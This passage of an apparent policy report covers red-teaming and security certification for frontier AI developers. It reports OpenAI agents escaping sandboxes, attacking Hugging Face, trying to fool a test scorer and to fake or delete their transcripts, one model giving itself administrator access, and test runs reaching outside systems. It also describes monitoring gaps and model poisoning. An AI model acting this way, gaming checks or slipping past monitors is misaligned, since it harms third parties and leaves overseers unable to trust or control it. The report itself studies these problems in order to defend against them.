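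Specifications would also require skills that ordinary red teams may lack. Testers would attack the systems that run models for customers, the training software, and the controls on training data and saved copies of the weights. They would also check whether an intruder could work faster by using the company's internal AI tools, such as an assistant that can search all of its code.

Vague guidance lets companies claim compliance while remaining vulnerable, but companies may reject very rigid rules. Person-years of testing are also easier to measure than the testers' skill. Gekker and colleagues would address this partly by approving elite teams in advance and rewarding them for finding flaws thoroughly. Somebody would have to choose the teams, and a short list would limit competition, which would benefit the firms on it. Irregular would presumably expect to be one of those firms.

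### A government programme in two parts

*AI Integrity* focuses more on secret tampering with models than on theft. It divides such an attack into two phases: breaking into the developer's systems, then corrupting the model. Because few people are good at both, the paper proposes that different teams test each phase.

In the first part, teams from the US intelligence agencies would try to get into the systems that hold training data and run training. In the second part, specialist firms such as Gray Swan AI, Palisade Research and Trail of Bits would start with some level of access and try to degrade a model or plant hidden behaviour in it.

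The specialists would work on isolated copies of the training systems, since an attack on a real training run could ruin the model and waste millions of dollars. *AI Integrity* says that this makes the tests less realistic, and that they may not be realistic enough. In the first rounds, the attackers would have full access, long timelines and knowledge of the defences. Later rounds would remove these advantages one by one to find out how much protection the defenders need to catch and block the attack. For example, if the defenders succeed only once the attackers no longer know how the data filters work, the company learns that its security depends on keeping the filters secret.

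Splitting the test makes it easier to staff, but the phases are never tested together. The intelligence team might reach the training systems and the specialists might corrupt an isolated copy of the model, both unnoticed, yet an intruder who tried both on the live system might set off an alarm. If the copy is better monitored than the live system, the specialists might instead be caught doing something a real intruder could do unnoticed.

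An attacker can poison public web pages or code that a developer will later collect, without breaking into anything. This kind of attack is particularly hard to test, and *AI Integrity* expresses uncertainty about how to do so for the first and largest stage of training. Later training might remove the poison, in which case the test would show little about the finished model. If the poison survives and proves hard to remove, the developer might have to restart the training run.

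The programme would begin with one or two large companies that volunteer, and add two or three more in its second year. By the third year, it could become compulsory for frontier developers with large federal contracts and for those that the government designates as critical infrastructure. These developers would have to take part but not to pass, so the programme would stop short of a hybrid scheme in which a contract depends on the result. In the voluntary years, the companies with the worst security would have the least reason to join.

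### Federal schemes that test something else

By August 2026, the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for federal reviews of models before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a way to test the hacking capabilities of advanced models, which is different from attacking developers to test their security. The results could show how much a thief would want a model, but not how easily he could steal it. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that many details remain confidential. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that the government also asks about developers' own defences. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has urged the White House to publish the framework, according to CBS News.

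On 16 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued guidance that is closer to this subject. It sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents when developers train or evaluate AI agents. The agencies call the technology "super intelligence" because, ExecutiveGov explains, a recent executive order directs them to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".

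The practices mainly concern agents that break out of their limits without anyone telling them to. According to National Law Review, the agencies distinguish ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which the computer system is the target, from a new category in which the AI system is the source. If an outsider uses a hidden instruction to trick an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the agent's action as instructed, so it doesn't fall into the new category. A foreign spy stealing a researcher's password is even further from the practices' main subject.

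Within that scope, the agencies support both red-teaming and outside review. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that developers should have people and AI systems attack the controls on agents before relying on them, and also attack the monitoring tools. Developers should also work with independent auditors and evaluators to assess the controls, monitoring and procedures for detecting incidents. After an incident, a developer should check that its strengthened controls would have caught it, for example by replaying what the agent did. This check resembles the retesting rule that Gekker and colleagues propose.

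Some of the same controls would hinder a human thief. The agencies advise developers to route agents' network access through a monitored gateway and to watch for any channel through which an agent could copy model weights. A red team that tested the gateway would learn something about both theft and escaped agents. But a developer could pass an audit against all of the guidance even if its help desk reset passwords for callers without verifying their identity.

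*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the isolated environments in which developers test models. It has no legal force, though National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. Two days before the guidance appeared, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Senators Cantwell and Rounds had urged the administration to make federal standards and independent testing mandatory. NIST is also considering separate guidance on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. That guidance would cover how to respond to incidents, including attacks on the systems themselves,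 but not how to prove that defences work.

### Stolen findings, secret flaws and scarce testers

A successful red team ends up with a working plan for stealing the weights, and perhaps the tools to carry it out. If the testers were given leg-ups, they may also hold design documents and employees' logins. A foreign intelligence service might find it easier to steal from the testers than from the developer. Gekker and colleagues want specifications to define how companies share such material safely. A developer could make testers work on its own machines and cancel their access when the test ends. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to record what the team found so that the company can fix it.

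*AI Integrity* proposes classifying the results so that adversaries can't use them, and sharing anonymised lessons among the participating companies. With only one or two companies in the pilot, it might be easy to guess which one a lesson came from. A bigger drawback is that customers and insurers can't read a classified report. One compromise would be to publish the scope of the test, the leg-ups, the time allowed and whether the repairs passed a retest, but keep the attack routes secret. This would tell a thief fairly little while letting outsiders distinguish a serious test from a token one.

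Government testers may also have a reason to hide what they find. Suppose an intelligence agency breaks in through an unknown flaw in software that thousands of organisations use, including some that the agency spies on. If it tells the developer, the software's maker will probably learn of the flaw and fix it for everyone, and the agency will no longer be able to use it. The agency therefore has a reason to keep quiet, or to avoid using its best techniques in the test. Leg-ups would partly solve this problem, since the agency could ask for the access that the flaw would have given it. The developer would learn how well its inner defences work, but the flaw would stay open to any other state that discovers it.

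This conflict shouldn't affect most ordinary findings, such as a weak password or an account with too much access, because the agency gains little by hiding them. For the rest, the developer and the agency could agree before the test which flaws the team must report. *AI Integrity* also proposes a centre through which agencies would warn developers about zero-days that affect their systems. Developers would still have to trust the agency to keep its word, because they couldn't easily tell what it had held back.

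The shortage of skilled testers may be the hardest problem to solve. Gekker and colleagues say that specifications must compensate for the scarcity of OC5 expertise, and many of the people who have it presumably work for governments already. Government teams also have other organisations to test. *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (eWeek, August 2026) describes CISA's simulated intrusions at two of them. On the timetable in *AI Integrity*, the government programme would reach at most five companies in its first two years, and attacking every frontier developer almost continuously would need far more people.

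AI agents could do some of the red-teaming, since they don't tire and a company can run many at once. But they may stray outside the agreed limits, and the October guidance advises using them only where they couldn't harm critical systems. A developer could follow that advice by letting AI agents attack an isolated copy of its network. It would still need people to attack the live network, where the weights are.

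## How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own security

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI tested its security in a way close to what the red-team proposals describe. It had AI agents attack copies of its training systems, fixed the flaws they found, and hired an outside firm to look for more. It had good reason to do this, since its agents had broken out of their test systems in July and again, on a smaller scale, in September. Most public information about the security tests comes from OpenAI, and outsiders have checked only parts of it.

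### OpenAI before the summer of 2026

OpenAI's 2024 post *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* outlined how the company protected the systems that hold its model weights, partly so that other laboratories could learn from it. Outsiders can learn from such a description what a company meant to build, but not whether it would keep attackers out. OpenAI moved towards attack testing in March 2025, when it hired the security firm SpecterOps. Its post from that month, *Security on the path to AGI*, also said that the company was adding monitoring to quickly detect harmful behaviour by its AI agents.

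A developer's contract with a red team is better evidence of its security than its own description, though how much better depends on the scope of the test, the time allowed and what the developer repairs afterwards.

OpenAI makes decisions about safeguards internally. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of its leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute had led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. It responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by retraining the software that screens for misuse. At least part of this work concerned jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its restrictions, so it provides little evidence about security against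 theft.

Meanwhile, the models were getting much better at hacking. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gives scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises with a hidden target. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. An attack test from that August could therefore have become outdated by the end of the year, even if OpenAI had not changed its network, because the models available to carry out attacks had improved.

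### The Hugging Face incident as an unplanned test

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws on its own. The models ran without their usual guardrails because OpenAI meant them to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They got out through a software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

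METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

As a security test, this gave the attackers a very large advantage, because they started inside OpenAI's systems. It therefore doesn't measure how hard it would be for an outsider to get in, but it does show that OpenAI's internal barriers failed to stop its own models from getting out, without any human directing them to leave. This also matters for theft, because a thief could use an agent's route from a research system to the internet to carry data out.

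OpenAI had safeguards, but its monitoring, the most relevant one, had a gap. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, such as the main training runs of frontier models, and didn't monitor every run in which a model could use tools. Before July, OpenAI could have truthfully told an auditor that it monitored its highest-risk work, though a good auditor would have asked for a list of the runs it left out.

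The SpecterOps contract would have helped only if the testers had tried to escape from a sandbox as well as break into the company. SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, which business customers often ask software companies for, are similarly limited because they apply only to the systems named in their scope. Even an accurate certificate has no bearing on an escape from a research cluster if it covers the service that customers use but not the research clusters.

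OpenAI had some evidence of trouble before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a run in which another internal model gave itself administrator access, and reports that training may have inadvertently rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. More frequent tests wouldn't have prevented that delay, because a company also needs someone with the authority to act on an alarming result.

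OpenAI said that its security team discovered the intrusion internally, and that Hugging Face's team had detected and stopped it on its own systems.

METR's investigation is the best outside account of the agents' behaviour, but it wasn't an audit of OpenAI's security. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. Their investigation didn't cover the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, the company's own investigation or its planned repairs, so the report doesn't show whether the repairs work.

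### The repairs, and a second escape

OpenAI announced its first changes in August. It required stronger isolation for runs that execute model-written code and arranged its networks so that breaking into one system should not be enough to reach the internet. It also extended monitoring to all training and evaluation runs in which its more capable models use tools. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. When an alert concerned a critical security boundary, staff were supposed to pause the run unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company paused some of its training for two weeks while it made these changes.

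On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and somebody cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later.

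The alarm worked, but the automatic stop failed. An assessor with a checklist could have confirmed in early September that OpenAI had both, but only a real or staged escape could have revealed that the automatic stop would fail. After the failure, OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since built what it calls a Control Room, which the company says can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command.

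OpenAI also replayed its recording of the July incident through the new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Federal agencies recommended this sort of check in their October guidance, and it is worth doing. But OpenAI built the system after studying that incident, so the replay doesn't show how well it would detect agents that behaved differently.

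The incidents extended well beyond Hugging Face. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

### The October red-team campaign

During the September pause, OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the new defences. It published the results on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Teams of agents worked on isolated copies of its infrastructure, with access to code and configuration details. Their goals included reaching an outside server, crossing internal security boundaries, and passing information between environments that should have been separate. The campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and involved far more work than a small human team could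 have done.

OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for purposes such as logging, and it said the agents found flaws in "almost every one of these services". The agents also found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in how OpenAI had configured its own services. Some of these flaws and errors let agents leave their sandboxes and reach the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying it patched software, restricted its networks and notified the suppliers. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October.

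OpenAI also said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether there were routes that were harder to exploit. Diario TI reports that the agents found fewer flaws as the campaign went on. This is encouraging if fewer flaws remained, but the agents may instead have run out of new attacks to try. OpenAI expects future models to find currently unknown flaws, and it plans to make these attacks part of deciding whether a new training run can continue. That would be an internal version of a hybrid scheme, with OpenAI designing the tests, running them on its own systems and judging the results.

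The company's claims differ a good deal in how much outside support they have:

| OpenAI's claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Its researchers found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool | Public vulnerability records, and a security notice from Node.js that credits OpenAI |
| Its agents found flaws in almost every connected service, and it repaired them | Public records for some of the open-source software; OpenAI's word for its internal systems |
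| The new monitoring would have caught the July escape early | OpenAI's own replay |
| It can stop a model's output within 35 seconds | OpenAI's own statement |
| It patched the flaws that METR and Redwood found in its production safeguards | OpenAI's assurance to the two organisations, which had not verified the patches by late October |

The last row refers to a pilot review in July and August, which found several flaws, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives the terms. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators weren't free to disclose what it had removed.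 The review was still valuable because it found flaws that OpenAI then had to fix. But the evaluators couldn't tell the public that the fixes worked, and a retest would have been the obvious next step.

By 18 November, OpenAI was describing its red-teaming as continuous. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says teams of its strongest models keep trying to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they shouldn't be able to contact. It also says nobody should rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models.

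### Cathedral's tests of both companies

Researchers at Cathedral Systems got into some of Anthropic's internal systems under the company's programme for reporting security flaws. Cathedral is a young security firm whose founders include former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. According to KultureGeek's *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité*, the researchers reached business, personnel and IT environments through other companies' software. Anthropic said they had not compromised its model weights, source code or users' conversations with Claude.

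If that is right, it is fairly good news about the weights, but the evidence is limited. Cathedral may have been unable to reach the weights, or may have stopped because it had already found something worth reporting. To tell which, an outsider would need to know whether Cathedral tried to go further, what the programme's rules allowed and which barriers remained. The break-in also fits with an incident at Anthropic that spring, when outsiders reportedly reached one of its models through a contractor's access. A test confined to a company's own software would not cover its suppliers, which are also part of its defences.

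OpenAI hired Cathedral in November for a security sprint, a short period in which many staff focus on finding and fixing flaws. Cathedral's researchers would use OpenAI's models and work alongside its own teams, which is closer to purple-teaming than to an unannounced attack. OpenAI had assigned a quarter of its product engineers to an earlier sprint, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence*. The engineers used Codex, the company's coding tool, to reproduce flaws in isolated environments and prepare patches for review. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reports that more than 250 people were involved and describes plans for a "Defense Factory" that would find, check and fix flaws continuously. OpenAI also more than quadrupled some of its bounty payments around the same time.

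TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* reports that the chief executive of Cathedral, an OpenAI contractor, said OpenAI was setting "an important example". He may be right, but praise from a contractor does not show that OpenAI is secure.

### Test environments that reached real systems

Attack tests can also harm people who never agreed to take part. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases of models reaching real systems from a third party's test environment. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed until it told them, according to a commentary in SC Media. In one case, other people's computers downloaded and ran a malicious package that a model had published to solve an exercise.

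OpenAI disclosed a similar failure in an evaluation with Irregular, the red-teaming firm whose researchers helped write RAND's report and the July agenda. The test environment was supposed to be isolated but had internet access, and an invented target shared its name with a real website, which the model attacked. Irregular later said that its customers' disclosures all came from the same problem in one scenario. It fixed the problem, notified those affected and described further checks on its environments.

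Irregular's advice on red-teaming could still be right, but this suggests that specifications for elite testers should cover the tester's own equipment as well as the team's skill and budget. A mistake by one popular testing firm can affect several developers at once, and a short list of approved firms would make this more likely.

The SC Media commentary proposes that testers keep a dated record of each run, including the version of the test environment and the network access it actually had. If the tester later found a fault, it would have to tell every customer whose runs had used the faulty set-up. This would add paperwork, but without it a developer might not find out for months that its supposedly isolated test had reached someone else's servers, and by then the tester might no longer have the logs to work out which runs were affected.

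### What AI testers change

The strongest case for continuous red-teaming is that AI has made one part of it much cheaper. In October 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system behind much of the world's cloud infrastructure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that agents listed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours and reproduced 1,724 of them in another 30 hours. The agents built working attacks on 948 distinct flaws, each of which would give an ordinary user full control of a machine. The run cost about $1.2 million in model use, or roughly $1,280 per flaw.

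At that price, a developer could search its most important software again whenever the software or the available models changed, instead of waiting for a yearly test. But the price excludes the people who designed the process and checked its results. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful attacks, and human reviewers found that 20 had succeeded by exploiting a different flaw from the one assigned. In those cases, a company that relied on the agents' reports would have patched the wrong flaw and believed it was safe.

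Repairs are also much slower than discovery. When the scan and manual analysis finished after ten days, the kernel's maintainers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws in the main code. That was fast by the usual standards, but a red team that finds flaws faster than anyone can fix them mostly adds to the backlog of unfixed flaws.

Attackers benefit from the same drop in cost. RAND's 2024 scale gives an OC3 operation up to $1 million, not far below the cost of the whole Linux run. A criminal group couldn't have bought the unreleased model, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI has described the hacking abilities of some freely downloadable models as only a few months behind the frontier. RAND's budgets may therefore understate what an OC3 group can now do against software. They are probably more accurate for bribery,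 burglary and the theft of insights, which searching code does little to test.

### Whether a model can test defences against its own kind

An obvious way for OpenAI to test whether its strongest model can escape is to ask it to try. If it succeeds, nobody has to trust the model, because engineers can reproduce the escape and close the route.

A failed attempt raises the usual doubts about red teams, and the tester may also have similar blind spots to the model in training. In that case, the test gives evidence about what that model could do, but not about what a human spy, another company's model or next year's version could do. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Related models might then build the defences, attack them and watch for intrusions, and they could all miss the same flaw.

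A model might also withhold some of what it finds. METR found that the agents in July extensively researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check them. Agents that would do this to pass a test might conceivably leave an escape route out of a report. This is a reason to doubt any such campaign, though it is not a known fault in the October one.

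OpenAI could reduce these problems by planting flaws and counting how many the agents report. It could also hire people or use another developer's model to attack the same systems, and compare the findings. If the new attackers found many flaws that the agents had missed, OpenAI would know not to treat the agents' failed attacks as evidence of security. Even with these checks, the October test could have missed flaws because the agents attacked copies, which may not contain the small configuration errors that accumulate on a live network. The September escape depended on such an error.

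### The November agreements with outside evaluators

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four independent evaluators. It did so partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work:

| Evaluator | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
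| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests after initial training miss |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to help find faults and improve alignment |

The evaluators will get unusually deep access, which may include unfinished models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on the work. Brundage and colleagues wanted auditors to have roughly this kind of access. It should make it much harder for OpenAI to satisfy the evaluators with documents alone.

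But almost all of the work concerns alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend. None of the four descriptions includes trying to steal the weights, bribe an employee or break in from outside. The reviews of monitoring come closest to testing security, because monitoring that catches a misbehaving agent might also catch a thief who has taken control of one. However good the four reports are, a customer would learn fairly little from them about whether a foreign state could copy OpenAI's weights.

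Adding tests for theft to the programme would also be hard to reconcile with the terms of access. CNA reports that AI companies already worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals, and in the summer pilot, the evaluators' devices never left OpenAI's premises. That precaution is sensible for people who read code, but a team testing for theft would need permission to try to get something out of the building, even if only a dummy file.

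## Common Criteria certificates for security products

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products such as firewalls, operating systems and the chips in bank cards. More than thirty countries recognise its certificates, and the US government requires them for many products in its national security systems. An AI developer might rely on certified products to store encryption keys or protect traffic between data centres. The scheme is also a useful precedent because its certificates have depended partly on an attack test for about 25 years.

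### From the vendor's claims to the certificate

The vendor starts by writing a security target, a document that sets out the product's security claims and specifies which parts will be evaluated. The security target often has to follow a protection profile, a standard list of requirements for one type of product. The vendor then chooses and pays a licensed laboratory. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), these laboratories are private companies that compare the product with the vendor's claims and do their own testing and vulnerability analysis. A national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The public can read the security target and a certification report, but not the laboratory's full technical report. An evaluation can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

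The testing does catch false claims that someone who read only the vendor's documents would miss. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, draws on experience as an evaluator at an accredited US laboratory. In one of the paper's examples, a product's security target lists twelve encryption options, but the product offers only nine. In another, a device accepts a login certificate that the evaluator has deliberately broken.

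A certificate covers one version of the product in one configuration, and only the parts inside the evaluation boundary. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar et al., 2023) cites a network camera whose evaluation assumed that no attacker could connect a malicious device to its local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the network connection, where many buyers would expect an attack.

The IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant device that banks used to protect encryption keys, had a similar gap. It held the highest rating under FIPS 140, a related US standard, but *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) explains that the evaluation left out the software that enforced the banks' rules. One rule split keys between two people so that neither could recover a key alone, and in 2001 researchers found a way around it. The SL5 draft suggests splitting keys to enforce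 two-person approval. A developer that bought certified hardware for this would need to check that the certificate also covered the approval software.

Customers may also never run the configuration that the laboratory tested. Patel says the instructions for it are usually in a separate supplement, which many administrators don't know exists. Some settings disappear when the device restarts. Even evaluators sometimes get stuck following the vendor's instructions and have to reset the device.

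### The attack test and its points table

Evaluators also look for vulnerabilities and try to exploit them. This analysis has five levels, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. At the lowest level, evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses. At the top two, they work methodically through the vendor's design evidence.

The level also determines how difficult an attack the product must resist. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) measures difficulty, which it calls attack potential, by adding points for five factors:

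| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack (upper limit of each band) | 1 day: 0; 7 days: 1; 14 days: 2; 1 month: 4; 2 months: 7; 3 months: 10; 4 months: 13; 5 months: 15; 6 months: 17; anything longer: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited access, or none needed 0; easy (less than a day and fewer than ten units) 1; moderate (less than a month and fewer than 100 units) 4; difficult (at least a month or 100 units) 10 |
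| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; custom-made 7; several custom-made types 9 |

A product fails if evaluators find a working attack that scores within the range it has to resist:

| Level of analysis | Attacks the product must resist | Name for the hardest of these attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 | Up to 9 points | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Up to 13 points | Enhanced-basic |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Up to 19 points | Moderate |
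| AVA_VAN.5 | Up to 24 points | High |

Attacks that score 25 or more are "beyond high", and no level requires a product to resist them.

Suppose a developer keeps its weights encrypted on a storage device, and a chip inside the device holds the key. A criminal buys a similar device and spends three months learning to work out the key from the chip's electromagnetic signals. He then bribes his way into the data centre for an afternoon, copies the encrypted weights and records the signals. The table compares his attack with a state programme against the same device:

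| Factor | Criminal's attack | State programme |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Three months: 10 | Two years: 19 |
| Expertise | One expert: 6 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge | A manual that the vendor shares in confidence: 3 | Closely held designs from a recruited engineer: 11 |
| Opportunity | One afternoon: 1 | Several months of access through a bribed technician: 10 |
| Equipment | Specialised measuring tools: 4 | Several custom-made tools: 9 |
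| Total | 24 | 57 |

The "high" range starts at 20 points, so the criminal's attack would cause a device to fail evaluation at AVA_VAN.5 but not at AVA_VAN.4. If he had needed a fourth month, the total would have been 27, and the device could have kept the highest certificate even though the attack worked.

The state programme scores 57, the table's maximum and more than twice the score at which the scale ends. A state could exceed the scale without the recruited engineer, the technician or the custom tools, because experts in several fields working for more than six months score 27, and RAND's OC4 operation has 100 people for a year. So even the highest certificate gives little assurance against an OC4 or OC5 operation that is willing to make the effort. The comparison is rough because RAND measures an attacker's resources, while Common Criteria measures the difficulty of one attack. According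 to the methodology, its values are also "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. A certified device can still help against states by removing the easy routes they would otherwise use first.

Many certificates provide much less assurance. According to Patel, evaluations based on protection profiles typically consider only basic attacks. An attack by one expert working for a month with public information, standard tools and unlimited access scores 10, which is above the basic range, so a firewall could be vulnerable to it and still pass. RAND would class this expert as roughly an OC2 attacker.

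Evaluators record some weaknesses that they judge too hard to exploit at the level they are testing. But FMV, a Swedish certification body, advises that they need to report only those one category harder, because they typically won't recognise the hardest ones as vulnerabilities. A developer therefore can't treat the report as a complete list of the routes a state might use.

The points table could be useful outside Common Criteria, for example in red-team reports. If a company gives its testers closely held design documents, the report could list the 11 points' worth of work they skipped. That figure would be easier to compare across companies than a statement that the testers had "extensive access".

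### ROCA and EUCLEAK

In 2017, researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in software that Infineon supplied with some of its security chips. The software generated encryption keys with a detectable pattern, which let attackers work out a private key from the matching public one. Infineon's chips had passed evaluations at high levels, and Estonia used them in identity cards that citizens could also use to vote online.

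The certificates didn't help Estonia discover the problem quickly. Janovsky and colleagues report that a memo from an affected Austrian organisation went to all EU members on 20 June 2017. It named two vulnerable products and the company that had assembled them, but not the maker of the chips. The Estonian government got the information it needed only in early September, shortly before municipal elections. Its cards used a different certified chip with the same software, so they were hard to connect to the products in the memo. Janovsky and colleagues built a tool called sec-certs to search certification documents. It later linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that referred to those 16. Not every reference means that two products share the flawed part, but a list like this would have given Estonia a starting point for its search.

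The flaw described in *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) went unnoticed for much longer. Infineon's security chips took slightly different amounts of time over one step in creating a digital signature. An attacker could recover a chip's secret key by measuring its electromagnetic signals for a few minutes. Roche demonstrated this on a YubiKey, a small device used to log in securely. He estimates that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years and was missed in about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 and nearly 30 smaller reviews of changes.

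The basic equipment cost about €10,000, though Roche also used a more expensive oscilloscope that he thinks was unnecessary. He told Infineon about the flaw in April 2024, and by late July the company had confirmed it had tested a fix. He still considers it safer to log in with an affected YubiKey than without one, since an attacker has to get hold of the device and often needs the victim's password too.

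Evaluators at these levels should have had an easier job than Roche, because they have the vendor's design evidence, whereas Roche had to work out Infineon's design from the outside. A defender of the scheme could still argue that the certificates were right, because Roche's attack scores 30 points, more than the chips had to resist. That total includes 19 points for the two years the project took, 6 for expertise, 1 for easy access and 4 for specialised equipment.

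The score also falls once somebody publishes the method. If another expert could follow Roche's paper and succeed within a month, the total would be only 15, or "moderate", even though the chip hadn't changed. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) recounts that the security firm NCC Group was already working on a request to reproduce the attack in late 2024.

Repeating the same kind of evaluation more often would probably not have exposed EUCLEAK much sooner. The flaw was there from the start, and dozens of evaluations missed it. Roche found it because he was free to spend two years on one suspicious operation, which few laboratories could do for a customer waiting for a certificate.

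### Vendors choose their own laboratories

Murdoch and colleagues argue that letting vendors choose the laboratory weakens the scheme. A vendor wants a certificate quickly and has reason to pick a laboratory that asks few questions. Under an earlier US scheme, the National Security Agency evaluated products itself, so vendors couldn't choose their evaluator.

Common Criteria has two safeguards against lenient evaluations. A government body makes the final decision, and it can withdraw the licence of a laboratory that does poor work. But Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its licence, and laboratories with high standards complained that they had lost business. Their evidence is from 2012 and includes no count of lenient evaluations, but the incentives could plausibly produce them.

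The best-known example is a payment terminal, the Ingenico i3300. A criminal could cut a small hole in its case and use a paperclip to connect to a wire that carried customers' PINs without encryption. Murdoch and colleagues found that no government body had ever certified the terminal, although Patel calls it certified. A British banking association ran its own scheme and called approved terminals "Common Criteria evaluated". A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but the scheme skipped the government's review. Murdoch and colleagues couldn't find out which laboratory did the evaluation and were refused a copy of the report.

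The terminal is therefore weak evidence against the full scheme, but it shows how a company can benefit from an official-sounding label. An AI developer could advertise an "SL4 evaluation" that no independent body had reviewed. A public register listing the laboratory, the boundary and the report would make the lack of review harder to hide.

### Vulnerabilities in certified products

Janovsky and colleagues matched 5,356 certificates against the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known flaws, and found 362 certified products with at least one listed flaw. This is probably an undercount, since many flaws never reach the database and smart-card makers rarely use it. However, the automatic matching made some mistakes and counted flaws in parts of a product that the vendor had left outside the certified boundary.

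About 59% of the flaws became public after certification, so the evaluators could not have looked them up. The other 41% were already public. Vendors may have fixed some of these before the evaluation, but buyers can't check this from the published documents.

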